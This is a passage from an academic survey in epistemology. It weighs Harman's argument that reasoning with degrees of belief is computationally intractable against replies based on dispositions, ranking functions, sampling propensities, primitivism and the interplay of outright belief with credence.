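Many Bayesians accept that nobody can be fully coherent and say that people should come as close as they can. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, compares this with the efficiency of cars. No car can be perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is better, other things being equal. Similarly, perfect fairness and generosity may be beyond everyone, but it is still better to be fairer and more generous.

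Christensen thus reverses Harman's priorities. According to a review of his 2004 book *Putting Logic in its Place* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that people have both outright beliefs and degrees of confidence. But he rejects the traditional requirement that a rational person's outright beliefs be consistent and include everything that follows from them. He thinks logic constrains rational opinion through the probability rules for degrees of belief.

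Harman's defenders might object that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Christensen agrees that people don't deserve blame for being incoherent, but he thinks "irrational" isn't always a word of blame. When people call someone with paranoid schizophrenia irrational, they don't imply that the person could do better. Millgram similarly argues that it may be pointless for someone who can't think clearly to try, but that this doesn't make their unclear thinking rational.

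It is less obvious that coming closer to coherence always improves a person's opinions. Suppose someone's evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for rain, but they believe to degree 0.6 both that it will rain and that it won't. They could become perfectly coherent by changing these degrees to 1 and 0, but their opinion about rain would then fit the evidence much worse. The words "other things being equal" allow for cases like this, but Christensen himself raises a harder one.

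Christensen imagines a logician who proves a theorem and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then says that a friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99 per cent of people prone to errors in reasoning, without their noticing any difference. The logician is among the 1 per cent who are immune, and the proof is correct. Because the theorem is a logical truth, the probability axioms require a degree of belief of 1. Christensen thinks that it would be irrational to remain certain after such a warning. The logician could easily be certain, so limited ability isn't the obstacle to satisfying the axioms. Christensen concludes that a person may have to violate the axioms to take proper account of evidence that they have made a mistake.

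Dogramaci doubts that full coherence is an ideal. Christensen had supported it with the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. This is plainly a failure of rationality. Christensen argued that a person who eliminated every mistake of this kind would be certain of all logical truths. Dogramaci answers with Harman's principle of avoiding clutter. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and she can reach the conclusion in one short step. She has no need to infer that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. A perfectly rational person with an ordinary memory would not draw most such conclusions.

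Christensen also compares ideal rationality with ideal chess. No human can play ideal chess, but everyone understands what it means to say that Garry Kasparov falls short of it. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move when their turn comes, while a believer often doesn't have to form an opinion. This supports Harman's view that a rational person adopts only the beliefs they have some use for. But Dogramaci applies the same idea to degrees of belief, so the idea gives no reason to abandon them.

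### Whether incoherent people have degrees of belief

Greco reads Christensen as holding that people do have degrees of belief but cannot keep them coherent. He replies on Harman's behalf with an old joke in which a lost tourist asks a Scottish villager the way to Aberdeen, and the villager answers, "Well, I wouldn't start from here." If people have only outright beliefs, advice on improving degrees of belief is just as unhelpful to them.

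Christensen would say that they have both, so Greco turns to what a degree of belief is. Ramsey, Savage and others proved representation theorems, which show that if a person's choices obey certain rules, one can describe the person as having a probability for each proposition and a value for each outcome, and as choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Many theorists define degrees of belief by this role in choice. On that definition, if someone's choices are far from obeying the rules, nothing in their mind plays the role, and they have no degrees of belief to improve.

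For example, suppose someone will pay up to £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and also up to £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it doesn't. The price of the rain ticket suggests a degree of belief in rain of 0.6, and the price of the other ticket suggests 0.4. There is no more reason to treat one figure as the person's real degree of belief than the other. If they would pay only £5.10 for each ticket, the two figures would be 0.51 and 0.49, and it would be reasonable to say that the person is about half confident of rain. Greco worries that if updating many beliefs coherently is intractable, people's choices may be too disorderly to fit any set of probabilities even this closely.

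Christensen can reject the definition. Greco calls it the orthodox approach in decision theory, but admits that it has opponents and is probably more popular in economics than in philosophy. Someone who thinks confidence is a familiar state of mind that affects choice but isn't defined by it can say that the person with the tickets is confident in an incoherent way. Even those who accept the definition would have to say how close to coherence is close enough. Greco cites two ways of measuring how nearly a person's choices fit the rules, but notes that both apply only to the values people give to outcomes, not to probabilities.

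Greco doesn't conclude that people lack degrees of belief. The poker player's choices can come close to obeying the rules when there are only two possibilities to consider. So if degrees of belief are defined by choices, the player can have a degree of belief of 0.3 in winning the hand, even if no set of probabilities would fit everything else the player might bet on.

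## Degrees of belief that are not stored as numbers

A poker player who gives 0.3 to winning a hand needn't have had that figure in memory before looking at the cards. Many defenders of degrees of belief would say that no degree of belief has to be stored as a number, and Harman would not object. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard cites a passage of *Change in View* in which Harman concludes that degrees of belief have to be implicit. Icard adds that this leaves open what an implicit degree of belief would be. A researcher who says "10 per cent" without having stored the figure must have produced it somehow, and defenders disagree about what the figure describes.

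### Dispositions to choose

Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson described an interpreter who watches what a person does and attributes to them the probabilities and values that make the best sense of it. On either account, someone can be 0.1 confident of rain without having that number stored in their head.

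If a person obeys Savage's rules for rational preference, their preferences determine a single probability for each proposition. But in Jeffrey's theory, even a complete preference ranking, which no human being could have, normally fits infinitely many probability functions. Real people have only fragments of such a ranking.

Suppose a scientist has applied for a national grant and a college grant. She would be more pleased to hear that she had won the national grant than the college one, but more upset to hear that she had missed the college grant. In Jeffrey's system, it follows that she thinks she is less likely to win the national grant. Her present prospects are an average of the good news and the bad, weighted by probability, so the weighted gains and losses must balance. If winning the national grant would be 90 points better than her present prospects and missing it 10 points worse,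 her probability of winning is 0.1, because 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10. If the figures for the college grant are 20 and 30, her probability is 0.6. But a preference ranking gives only the order of the four pieces of news, without point values, so it determines which grant she thinks more likely but not by how much.

Jeffrey also thinks people could be unaware of their own degrees of belief. If the scientist's choices fit any probability from 0.05 to 0.3 for the national grant, an answer of "10 per cent" or "20 per cent" would agree with her degree of belief. If she says "50 per cent", she is wrong about her own degree of belief.

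Offering her bets may not be a good way to narrow the range. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that in one sense degrees of belief can't be betting rates, because a person's confidence in something may differ from their confidence that it would happen if they bet on it. For example, someone who is 0.8 confident of sleeping well tonight might refuse to pay £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if they do, because having so much at stake would keep them awake.

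In *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, Rowbottom (2021) also uses dispositions to account for the probabilities that Harman thinks people must have in advance. Rowbottom accepts that beliefs involve mental representations, but argues that conditional degrees of belief needn't. On this account, a doctor's degree of belief of 0.8 in measles given a rash is a disposition to become 0.8 confident of measles on coming to believe that there is a rash. Rowbottom compares this to the way people are disposed to believe that half of 888,888,888,888 is 444,444,444,444 before they have ever represented either number. The doctor could therefore have a billion conditional degrees of belief without storing any of them.

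Treating degrees of belief as dispositions removes the problem of memory but not the problem of computation. People are disposed to get the division right because they know how to halve an 8 and can repeat the step. Something in the doctor must similarly turn "fever and rash" into one degree of confidence and "fever, rash and cough" into another, for a billion combinations, and an appeal to dispositions doesn't explain how. Harman can accept that a doctor's choices fit a set of probabilities and still explain them by outright beliefs, such as the belief that a child with a fever and a rash probably has measles. Icard similarly worries that the probabilities an observer infers from behaviour may not be what produces it, even if the brain does use probabilities.

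### Comparisons and ranks

Rowbottom imagines a boy who runs across a wooden bridge without hesitating but will only walk across a glass-bottomed one. The boy is more confident that the wooden bridge will hold him, but nothing he does suggests that he is more confident by a definite amount. Perhaps people only make comparisons like this, and theorists use numbers to summarise them.

Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, criticised theories on which belief can be measured exactly, and offered axioms for comparisons that yield an upper and a lower probability instead. For example, suppose someone is surer of rain than of drawing a red ball from a bag in which 3 of the 20 balls are red, but less sure of rain than they would be of drawing red if 6 were. Their confidence in rain then lies between 0.15 and 0.3. To narrow this range to close to a single figure, they would have to judge,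 say, that rain is likelier than drawing red from a bag with 211 red balls in a thousand but less likely than if there were 212, and few people have an opinion that precise. If they state a number within the range, it fits their opinion no better than the numbers near it.

Comparisons alone don't avoid Harman's combinatorial explosion. Someone who wants to be ready for new evidence must know how rain compares with the bag given a dark sky, given a dark sky and a falling barometer, and so on. Ordering a billion combinations is at least as hard as assigning them numbers, unless the order follows from something simpler.

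Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, derive the order from a short list of rules. In their system, every complete combination of truth and falsity has a rank, which is a whole number that measures how surprising the combination would be. A rank of 0 means that it would be no surprise. A proposition has the rank of the least surprising combination in which it is true. Ranks correspond to orders of magnitude of probability, so that rank n means a probability of the order of ε^n, where ε is a very small number. Taking the smaller of two ranks therefore replaces adding probabilities, and adding ranks replaces multiplying them:

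- rank(A or B) = the smaller of rank(A) and rank(B)
- rank(A and B) = rank(A) + rank(B given A)

Goldszmidt and Pearl match the ranks to ordinary words. A person believes A if not-A has rank 1, strongly believes it if not-A has rank 2, and very strongly believes it if not-A has rank 3. If A and not-A both have rank 0, the person finds both believable.

In their example, the hosts of a formal party have invited Mary and Bill, and accept the rule that if Mary goes, Bill will stay at home. They give the rule a strength of 4, which assigns rank 5 to the combination where both guests come and rank 0 to all the others. The hosts then see that Mary is very well dressed, and come to believe very strongly that she is going. They update by a version of Jeffrey's rule, so the combinations that include Mary keep their ranks and the others go up by 3.

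| Who comes | Beforehand | Mary dressed up | Hunch about Bill, on its own merits | Hunch about Bill, all things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mary only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bill only | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

After the hosts see the dress, the least surprising combination that includes Bill has rank 3, so they believe very strongly that he will stay at home. Someone then tells them of a strong hunch that Bill is coming. If this person hasn't seen Mary's dress, the hosts can let the hunch count for three steps on its own merits, and move the combinations with Bill down by 3. They are then undecided about Bill and undecided about Mary, but still strongly believe that the two won't both come. If the person has already taken everything into account, including the dress, the hosts should end up believing very strongly that Bill is coming. Mary's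 coming then has rank 2, so they strongly believe that she will stay away. (Goldszmidt and Pearl give this rank as 3, but their formula gives 2, because of the combination in which both come.)

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who introduced ranks of this kind, required a rank for every combination, so thirty propositions would again need about a billion ranks. Goldszmidt and Pearl store only the rules. Preparing n rules takes a number of consistency checks roughly proportional to n^2 × log n. Each question afterwards takes a number of checks that grows with log n, which is about 20 for 1,000 rules. Each check is a satisfiability problem like Waltraud's guest list, slow in general but fast for simple if-then rules like the one about fresh bread.

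Uncertain evidence is harder to handle. If several uncertain observations arrive together and the hosts want to set their final confidence in each, all things considered, they also need a rank for every combination of the observations. Goldszmidt and Pearl call this hopeless when there are many observations. The hosts can avoid it by taking each observation on its own merits, one after another. But they then have to repeat the calculation for every question, because the updated ranks may have no description as short as the original rules.

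The system stores only a few coarse numbers, the strengths of the rules. This is a good answer to the charge that graded belief needs too much memory, and it brings graded belief close to Harman's outright beliefs of varying strength. But it also means that small doubts never add up. Suppose a fair lottery is certain to have a winner. If each ticket's winning had rank 1, "some ticket wins" would have rank 1 too, and a person would have to believe that no ticket wins. So every ticket's winning must have rank 0, whether there are two tickets or a million, even though people are surer of losing when there are a million.

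A rank therefore can't single out 10 per cent as a person's degree of belief. Strictly, ε is smaller than any ordinary fraction, so probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both have rank 0. Even with a larger unit, such as a factor of ten for each step, 10 per cent would still share its rank with a range of nearby figures.

### Imagined cases

A person asked whether a room is likely to contain a chair might imagine a few rooms. Icard develops this idea into an account of what a degree of belief is. In his account, people have an internal model of how things tend to go together, and the model generates imagined cases, or samples, at random. A person's degree of belief in a proposition is the model's propensity to produce cases in which the proposition is true. The mind stores the model, and the probability is only implicit in how the model behaves.

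Icard's example is a small network for rooms that may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink or a stove. A positive weight links two objects that tend to occur together, such as a sink and a stove, and a negative weight links two that don't, such as a chair and a stove. To imagine a room, the network repeatedly picks one of the five objects at random, adds up the weights between it and the objects currently in the room, and includes it with probability

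1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

If the room contains only a sink, the total for the stove is 1.1, so the network includes the stove with probability 0.75. If the room also contains a chair, the chair's weight of −1.1 cancels the sink's, and the probability is 0.5. After enough of these steps, the objects in the room count as one sample.

Evidence is easy to add. When the person learns that a room has a window and a lamp, they keep those two objects in place and let the others vary. A chair then appears in 81 per cent of samples. If the room has a stove and a sink instead, a chair appears in 24 per cent. Icard counts 80 such conditional probabilities, which all follow from ten weights. With 40 objects there would be over a trillion possible rooms but only 780 weights. The number of weights stays small because the structure is again simple, with weights only for pairs of objects. Icard notes that sinks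 and chairs, which usually don't go together, might do so in rooms with a minibar, and a network of pairs can't represent this.

Nothing in the network has the value 0.81, and the person cannot access that value directly. They can only estimate it by drawing samples. Suppose a person's model produces an event in 10 per cent of cases, and they judge its likelihood by imagining ten cases. The event will appear in none of them about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10) and in exactly one about 39 per cent of the time (10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9). So the same person, with the same model, might say "0 per cent" on Monday, "10 per cent" on Tuesday and "20 per cent" on Wednesday. They would need about 225 samples to reduce the typical error to 2 percentage points.

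Zero is a bad estimate of the probability of something that happens one time in ten. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) observe that frequencies in small samples tend to be too extreme, and propose that people adjust for this by combining the sample with a general prior expectation. One simple adjustment is to count one extra hit and one extra miss.

| Hits in ten samples | How often this happens | Frequency | Adjusted estimate |
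|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.3 or more | 0.33 or more |

The adjusted estimates are never 0, but they average 0.17 when the underlying propensity is 0.1. They also break the rules of probability. Someone who judged ten equally likely outcomes this way, when exactly one of them must occur, would on average give each 0.17, for a total of about 1.7 instead of 1. The underlying propensities are coherent because they are the real probabilities of a physical process. On the sampling account, people can therefore have coherent degrees of belief and still give incoherent answers.

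It is then unclear which number is the person's degree of belief. If it is the propensity, a stated figure is an estimate of something the person can't observe, and may be very inaccurate. Icard accepts that people can't introspect their propensities, but replies that they can't introspect the probabilities an observer would derive from their choices either. The propensity has an exact value for a given model at a given moment. But a person may build a different model when the question is worded differently, so there may be no single value that lasts from one conversation to the next.

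Rare disasters are a harder case. Icard cites an estimate by the psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues that drivers who imagined the outcomes of texting at the wheel in proportion to how often they really occur would need 700 million samples for an even chance of imagining a disaster. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people imagine extreme outcomes far more often than their probability warrants, so that they take them into account. A hiker who sees a snake may at once imagine a bite, yet say on reflection that the snake is very probably harmless. Icard is inclined to treat her inflated tendency to imagine a bite as her real state of uncertainty, because it guides what she does. Her judgment on reflection would then belong to some other state of mind.

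Not everything a person imagines counts towards a degree of belief. Icard might keep picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare, but this would not affect how he walked past it. Drawing on Hume, Wu (2026) argues more generally in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that arriving at the right probability is not enough for belief, since people also draw conclusions within suppositions they don't accept. A novelist may have a vivid model of a sea on which most ships sink and still book a ferry. A sampling propensity is a degree of belief only if it responds to evidence and influences what the person does outside the imagined situation.

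Some opinions don't come from imagined cases. Icard thinks it very likely that P ≠ NP because of what experts think and the mathematical evidence, not because he can picture more situations in which it is true than in which it is false. Similarly, if a researcher arrived at a "10 per cent" chance of catastrophe by averaging colleagues' published figures, the number would not measure any propensity to sample catastrophic outcomes.

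Where sampling applies, it supplies the process that an appeal to dispositions leaves out. It needs little memory, and a few rough samples may take no more effort than ordinary imagination. The hardness results still apply, since Icard grants that drawing exact samples is in general as hard as calculating exactly, so he expects the mind's samples to be biased. Harman could also accept much of the account. Each imagined room either contains a chair or doesn't, and the degree appears only over many samples. *Change in View* is also about how people revise their explicit beliefs by reasoning, whereas the processes Icard describes are largely unconscious. His account is mainly a theory of where people's confidence comes from, and it leaves open whether they then reason with degrees or with outright beliefs.

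### Degree of belief as a basic concept

Before she helped raise the problem about bets, Lina Eriksson and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every attempt to define degrees of belief by bets or preferences fails. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has no preferences. He can still think one thing more likely than another, but he makes no choices that would reveal this. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept, one that the best theory of rational belief and decision uses without defining it in simpler terms.

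Primitivists don't define degrees of belief by choices, so they can answer Greco's worry that people whose choices fit no set of probabilities have no degrees of belief. Primitivism also makes the problem about bets less serious. A cold thermometer slightly cools the tea it measures, but that doesn't show that the tea had no temperature. Similarly, a bet on sleeping well can be a poor measure of a degree of belief that exists whether or not anyone bets.

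Primitivism does little to answer Harman, however, because it implies nothing about how much a mind must store or compute. If people store their degrees of belief and update them by conditionalization, Harman's count of combinations still applies. If they don't, primitivists still need to explain how the degrees change with new evidence. They could adopt Icard's sampling process as a theory of what produces degrees of belief, rather than of what they are.

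Icard also asks what the numbers mean. He quotes Christensen, who is more confident that the sun will set tonight than that he will eat Italian sausages. This comparison shows that one belief is firmer than the other, but not that either has a numerical value. Ramsey got the numbers from bets, and Icard gets them from propensities, which are already numerical. Someone who treats degree of belief as a basic concept needs another source for them.

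Primitive concepts can have numerical values. In the early nineteenth century, chemists assigned relative weights to atoms without knowing what atoms were made of. They weighed the quantities in which elements combined, and could check the results from different compounds against each other. A primitivist could use bets, comparisons with a bag of balls, and people's own statements as evidence in the same way, without defining degree of belief by any of them. A researcher's "10 per cent" would then be the researcher's own degree of belief if it agreed with the other evidence, such as which precautions they think worth paying for and what would surprise them.

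These signs might fit any degree of confidence from 3 to 30 per cent. A primitivist could say that there is an exact value in that range that nobody can find, or that the researcher's confidence is imprecise. Both views are compatible with treating degree of belief as a primitive concept. The second assumes less, and it fits the difficulty people have in saying whether their confidence is 0.1 or 0.11.

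## Having both outright beliefs and degrees of belief

A researcher may have only a rough degree of confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, while simply believing that the conference ends on Friday. Many epistemologists now hold that people have both attitudes, and that neither is a mere by-product of the other. But if people already have degrees of belief, it isn't obvious what outright beliefs add. *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (Staffel 2019) quotes Jeffrey's 1970 statement of this challenge. Jeffrey thought that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief and used it to feed a better theory. He hoped that something of value was left in the ordinary notion, but he had not clearly seen it.

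### Ignoring small chances of error

The most popular answer is that outright beliefs let people ignore small chances of error. This answer adopts Harman's concern with complexity and resembles Holton's account of settling a question. For example, someone packing for a vegan brunch who believes that the cookies contain no animal products can just take them, while someone who is only highly confident of this still has to consider what happens if the cookies contain butter.

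In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (2015), Greco quotes the philosophers Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder, who write that people with infinite cognitive resources would have no need for outright belief. Ross and Schroeder use the complexity of reasoning with degrees of belief to explain why people don't reason with them alone, whereas Harman used it to argue that people don't generally reason with them.

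In Staffel's example, someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but has forgotten where the match is. They give New York and Boston a probability of 0.48 each, and Los Angeles 0.04. They think the probability of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles. The full calculation is

P(rain) = 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If the person takes it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, which they consider equally likely, they can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. This answer is slightly off but takes less work to reach.

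Dropping one city saves little, but the savings multiply when there are many open questions. Thirty yes/no propositions have about a billion combinations of answers, but someone with outright beliefs about twenty-five of the propositions has only 32 combinations left to consider. Staffel notes that, according to Cooper's work on Bayesian networks, updating is easier when the reasoner already knows whether many of the propositions are true.

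The philosopher Alexander Dinges objects that degrees of belief might simplify reasoning too, and Palmira discusses his objection in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* (2023). Someone who has worked out that rain is 77 per cent likely, for example, can forget about the three cities and use that number to decide whether to take an umbrella. Palmira denies that degrees of belief simplify reasoning, but thinks that belief, acceptance and imagination all can. This makes Jeffrey's challenge harder to meet, because a person could assume for the sake of the calculation that the match isn't in Los Angeles, without believing it. Staffel replies that people can choose to assume almost anything, but usually don't choose what they take for granted when they frame a problem. So acceptance may play the same role as belief, but people need some automatic way of settling things before they can start calculating.

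Outright belief might also serve another purpose. Lara Buchak argues that people need it for moral judgement. If most of the audience at a concert used forged tickets, one can be very confident that Hans, an audience member, did too, but it would be unfair to blame him on that basis alone. Buchak thinks that blame requires an outright belief, and that statistics alone can't justify one. Staffel agrees about Hans, but asks why high confidence based on the right kind of evidence couldn't justify the blame directly. Civil courts do roughly this when they find for the side that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, without being sure enough to believe it. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, argues that outright belief may have several roles, which would make simplification only part of the answer to Jeffrey.

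### A degree of 1 within a context

While the person works out the chance of rain, they reason as if they were certain that the match isn't in Los Angeles. Clarke (2013), in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, argues that an outright belief is a degree of belief of 1, and that a person's degrees of belief depend on which possibilities they are taking seriously. Greco defends a similar view, on which outright beliefs first narrow the possibilities to a manageable number, and degrees of belief then divide up those that remain. Any proposition that is true in all the remaining possibilities has a probability of 1.

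An obvious objection is that people aren't certain of most things they believe. Greco looks at his computer and believes that it is 9:55, but he wouldn't bet his life on it to win a penny. Greco and Clarke reply that the bet changes what the person believes. Greco doesn't consider that the clock might be wrong until he is offered the bet, and then his degree of belief that it is 9:55 falls below 1.

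Greco gives another example in which Huey, Dewey and Louie explain a board game to Scrooge and assure him that a die can only land on one of its six faces. Scrooge then offers them a bet. If the die lands on a face, each of them gets a nickel, but if it balances on an edge, he gets their savings and half of everything they ever earn. Huey now says that it might land on an edge. None of them has learned anything new about dice, but the possibility has become worth considering. If each of them stood to lose $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of an edge would cost each of them a dollar on average, twenty times the nickel they could win.

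This proposal easily explains why a person's outright beliefs should be consistent. If each of a hundred beliefs has a probability of 1, so does their conjunction, and they can't contradict one another. If belief only required a probability of 0.99, the lottery paradox would return. On Greco's view, a person who takes each ticket's chances seriously, like Lottie, doesn't believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. Greco says only that outright belief requires a degree of belief of 1, not that the two are the same, because of cases like Indira's coin tosses.

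The proposal has the awkward consequence that a person can be certain of something in one context and uncertain of it in another while having exactly the same evidence. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* (2024) rejects this. How serious the problem is depends largely on what the number 1 stands for. In *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (2024), an exchange between Clarke and Staffel, Staffel insists on distinguishing mental states from the models that represent them. A model can use the number 1 both for someone who is permanently certain of something and for someone who takes it for granted for a few minutes, so the shared number doesn't show that they are in the same mental state.

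### Staffel's puzzle

A person who moves from one context to another has to decide which possibilities to ignore, and then adjust their other degrees of belief to fit. Deciding what to ignore is again the frame problem. The economist John Harsanyi, and later Clarke, proposed that people make the adjustment as if they had conditionalized on the possibilities they still take seriously. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because the person hasn't learned that the other possibilities are false.

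In the tennis example, the person starts with a degree of belief of 0.96 that the match is in New York or Boston. They raise this to 1 and divide each city's 0.48 by 0.96 to get 0.5. This is easy because they have all the figures. But the location of the match may also affect who will play, whether a friend can come and how much the tickets cost, and the person would have to adjust their degrees of belief about these too. Pseudo-conditionalization is formally the same rule as conditionalization, so it is just as hard in general. People therefore seem to need this computation to use outright beliefs, which were supposed to spare them from it.

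Greco raises a related problem. Suppose a friend tells him that a party starts at eight, and he believes it. He then remembers that it is a surprise party, where arriving late would be a disaster, so he checks the invitation. Some philosophers would say that his degree of belief was slightly below 1 all along, and that he merely ignored the difference. But then he must also have kept track of the chance that his friend was mistaken, that he misheard, and so on, and updated these chances with each new piece of evidence. Greco asks why people would ignore possibilities while planning if they still had to track them in the background. He thinks that people assign degrees of belief to possibilities only when they take them seriously. This view avoids the background tracking, but it leaves open how people arrive at a degree of belief for a possibility they had been ignoring.

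Staffel considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is that people may rarely change what they take for granted, and so rarely have to make the adjustment. She can't rule this out, but defenders of context-dependent belief usually say that such changes are common. For example, someone tells a friend that the bus will get them there by six, then starts to doubt it as soon as the friend says how bad it would be to arrive late.

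Pseudo-conditionalization might instead be an ideal that people ought to approximate. Staffel thinks this defence could work for ordinary coherence but not for pseudo-conditionalization, because outright belief is supposed to save effort. She imagines a university that provides bicycles to help students cross campus faster but forbids riding them faster than walking pace. That can't be the right rule for using the bicycles, since following it would make them pointless. Her argument assumes that the main purpose of outright belief is to save effort. If outright beliefs also matter for blame, for instance, there could be a reason to manage them in a demanding way.

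### The cost of leaving the rest alone

Staffel's solution is to deny that people pseudo-conditionalize. They must use some simpler method, and any simpler method will sometimes leave their degrees of belief incoherent. She illustrates this with figures for two propositions, which we can take to be that a bus will be on time and that a café will be open. Someone who starts to take it for granted that the bus will be on time could adjust all their other degrees of belief, or could round their degree of belief in that proposition up to 1, rule out the bus being late, and leave the rest alone.

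| Proposition | Nothing ruled out | Bus taken for granted, rest adjusted | Bus taken for granted, rest left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus on time, café open | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.86 |
| Bus on time, café shut | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| Bus late, café open | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus late, café shut | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus on time | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Café open | 0.87 | 0.896 | 0.87 |

The last column breaks the probability rules. The person is certain that the bus will be on time, but their degrees of belief in the two ways that could happen add up to only 0.96. Suppose they sell one ticket that pays £10 if the bus is on time and the café is open, and another that pays £10 if the bus is on time and the café is shut. At their own prices they would get £8.60 and £1, or £9.60 in total. Since they take it for granted that the bus will be on time, they should expect to pay out £10 on one ticket and lose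 40p.

A loss of 40p is small, and Staffel argues that this is typical. When someone rounds up a degree of belief that is already close to 1, the adjustments they neglect are small, and so is the resulting incoherence. The incoherence can even make some answers more accurate. In the tennis example, dropping Los Angeles without adjusting the other cities gives 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.768 for rain, which is closer to the correct figure of 0.772 than the coherent shortcut's 0.8. But the same method gives 0.192 for no rain, which is further from the correct figure of 0.228 than the coherent shortcut's 0.2.

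The errors stay small only if the neglected possibilities have a low combined probability. A person who ignored ten possible venues with a probability of 0.04 each would be ignoring 40 per cent of the total probability. Even a small probability can matter if the stakes are high. Someone deciding whether to buy travel insurance shouldn't assume that they won't have an accident, however unlikely one is. Staffel thinks that people often do attend to small risks when a mistake would be serious, as the friend's reaction to the bus suggests. But they have to notice that the stakes are high, and they may not if they have stopped thinking about the possibility of an accident.

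She also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's suggestion that memory stores information rather than confidence, so that people never had a stock of background degrees of belief to adjust. Asked for the capital of Iceland, a person becomes confident of "Reykjavik" because the name comes to mind easily and brings related facts with it. If people generate their confidence in each possibility separately, nothing ensures that the results add up to 100 per cent. With five possible venues at 5, 5, 50, 20 and 20 per cent, someone who didn't think of the first two might still give the others 50, 20 and 20, for a total of 90.

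Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, replies to Staffel with a tractable version of pseudo-conditionalization. It relies on outright beliefs about which propositions influence the probability of which others, such as a mechanic's belief that a car's colour makes no difference to its brakes. In a Bayesian network, such beliefs determine which arrows to leave out. Kinney thus uses outright beliefs differently, to simplify the connections between uncertain propositions instead of removing the uncertainty. But a person who wrongly believed that two things were unconnected could make large mistakes while remaining coherent.

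### Whether people reason with degrees

The tennis example assumes that people can use degrees of belief as premises. In her earlier paper, Staffel defends this against an argument she finds in *Change in View*, separate from the argument about complexity. According to this argument, people can't reason with degrees of belief because only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning, and degrees of belief are implicit. She accepts the first premise. But even if degrees of belief are normally implicit, they might still become explicit for a moment, as the answer to 104 + 3 does. Harman would need to show that this never happens.

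Staffel's examples suggest that it does. In one, Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will be his next boss, and that Hinz and Kunz would promote him but Waltraud would not. He treats the three as equally likely, so he becomes two-thirds confident that he will be promoted. His premises include outright beliefs, but his conclusion is a degree of belief. Staffel also cites a brain-imaging study by Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson, who found different patterns of activity when people judged whether an argument was valid and whether its conclusion was likely. This is evidence that people use different processes for the two tasks, but weaker evidence that they reason with degrees of belief, because someone who judges that a conclusion is likely could be forming an outright belief about its probability.

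Staffel's main reply to the complexity argument is that people can produce conditional degrees of belief when they need them. She imagines watching a Formula 1 race in which Jenson Button is second with many laps to go, and being 0.8 confident that he will finish second. Then his team tells him to slow down because he is running out of fuel, and her confidence drops to 0.05. She is very unlikely to have already had a degree of belief about where Button would finish given a fuel shortage in lap 34, along with similar ones for every other driver and problem. But she could work it out from what she knew about racing, since the drivers behind him would be faster and were unlikely all to drop out.

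This is a convincing description of what people do, but it may not be a case of conditionalization. Staffel might have worked out what Button's chances would be if he had a fuel problem and then applied the rule, or she might have gone straight from the news to her new opinion. She says her argument doesn't depend on which she did. But if she went straight to the new opinion, she didn't use the rule, and Harman could say that she used outright beliefs about racing to infer what was likely.

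She also replies that the mind's fast, automatic processes can handle far more information than conscious thought. Some philosophers would deny that such processes are reasoning. John Broome, for example, holds that reasoning is something a person actively does by applying a rule, so merely calling premises to mind and letting a conclusion pop up doesn't count. Staffel answers with a story in which Waltraud says that her fiancé, Gottlob, is away on business, and Franz then mentions seeing him with another woman in a dingy restaurant. The listener immediately concludes that Gottlob is lying. They didn't set out to conclude this or consciously apply a rule, but it would be odd to deny that they reasoned.

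Staffel is right that an account of reasoning should include cases like this, and if automatic inference from outright beliefs is reasoning, then so is automatic inference from degrees of belief. But this doesn't show how much the automatic processes can do. In her 2019 paper, she denies that they can carry out pseudo-conditionalization, because the evidence suggests that people at best approximate it. She therefore holds that people use rough methods to reason with degrees of belief, not that unconscious thought avoids the combinatorial explosion. Similarly, Dogramaci (2018) holds in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* that degrees of belief are rational when people base them on reasoning that follows plausible rules.

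### How much of Harman's position survives

Philosophers who accept both attitudes for the sake of simplicity agree with Harman that people can't manage everything with probabilities and have to take most things for granted. Staffel also agrees that nobody has the stock of conditional probabilities he described, but she argues that he wrongly took it to be the only way of reasoning with degrees of belief, and so rejected such reasoning altogether. This is a little unfair, because he allowed for special cases, but those cases may be very common. Every day, people decide things like whether to take an umbrella, catch a later bus or bet on a horse by weighing a few uncertain possibilities against a background of things they simply believe.

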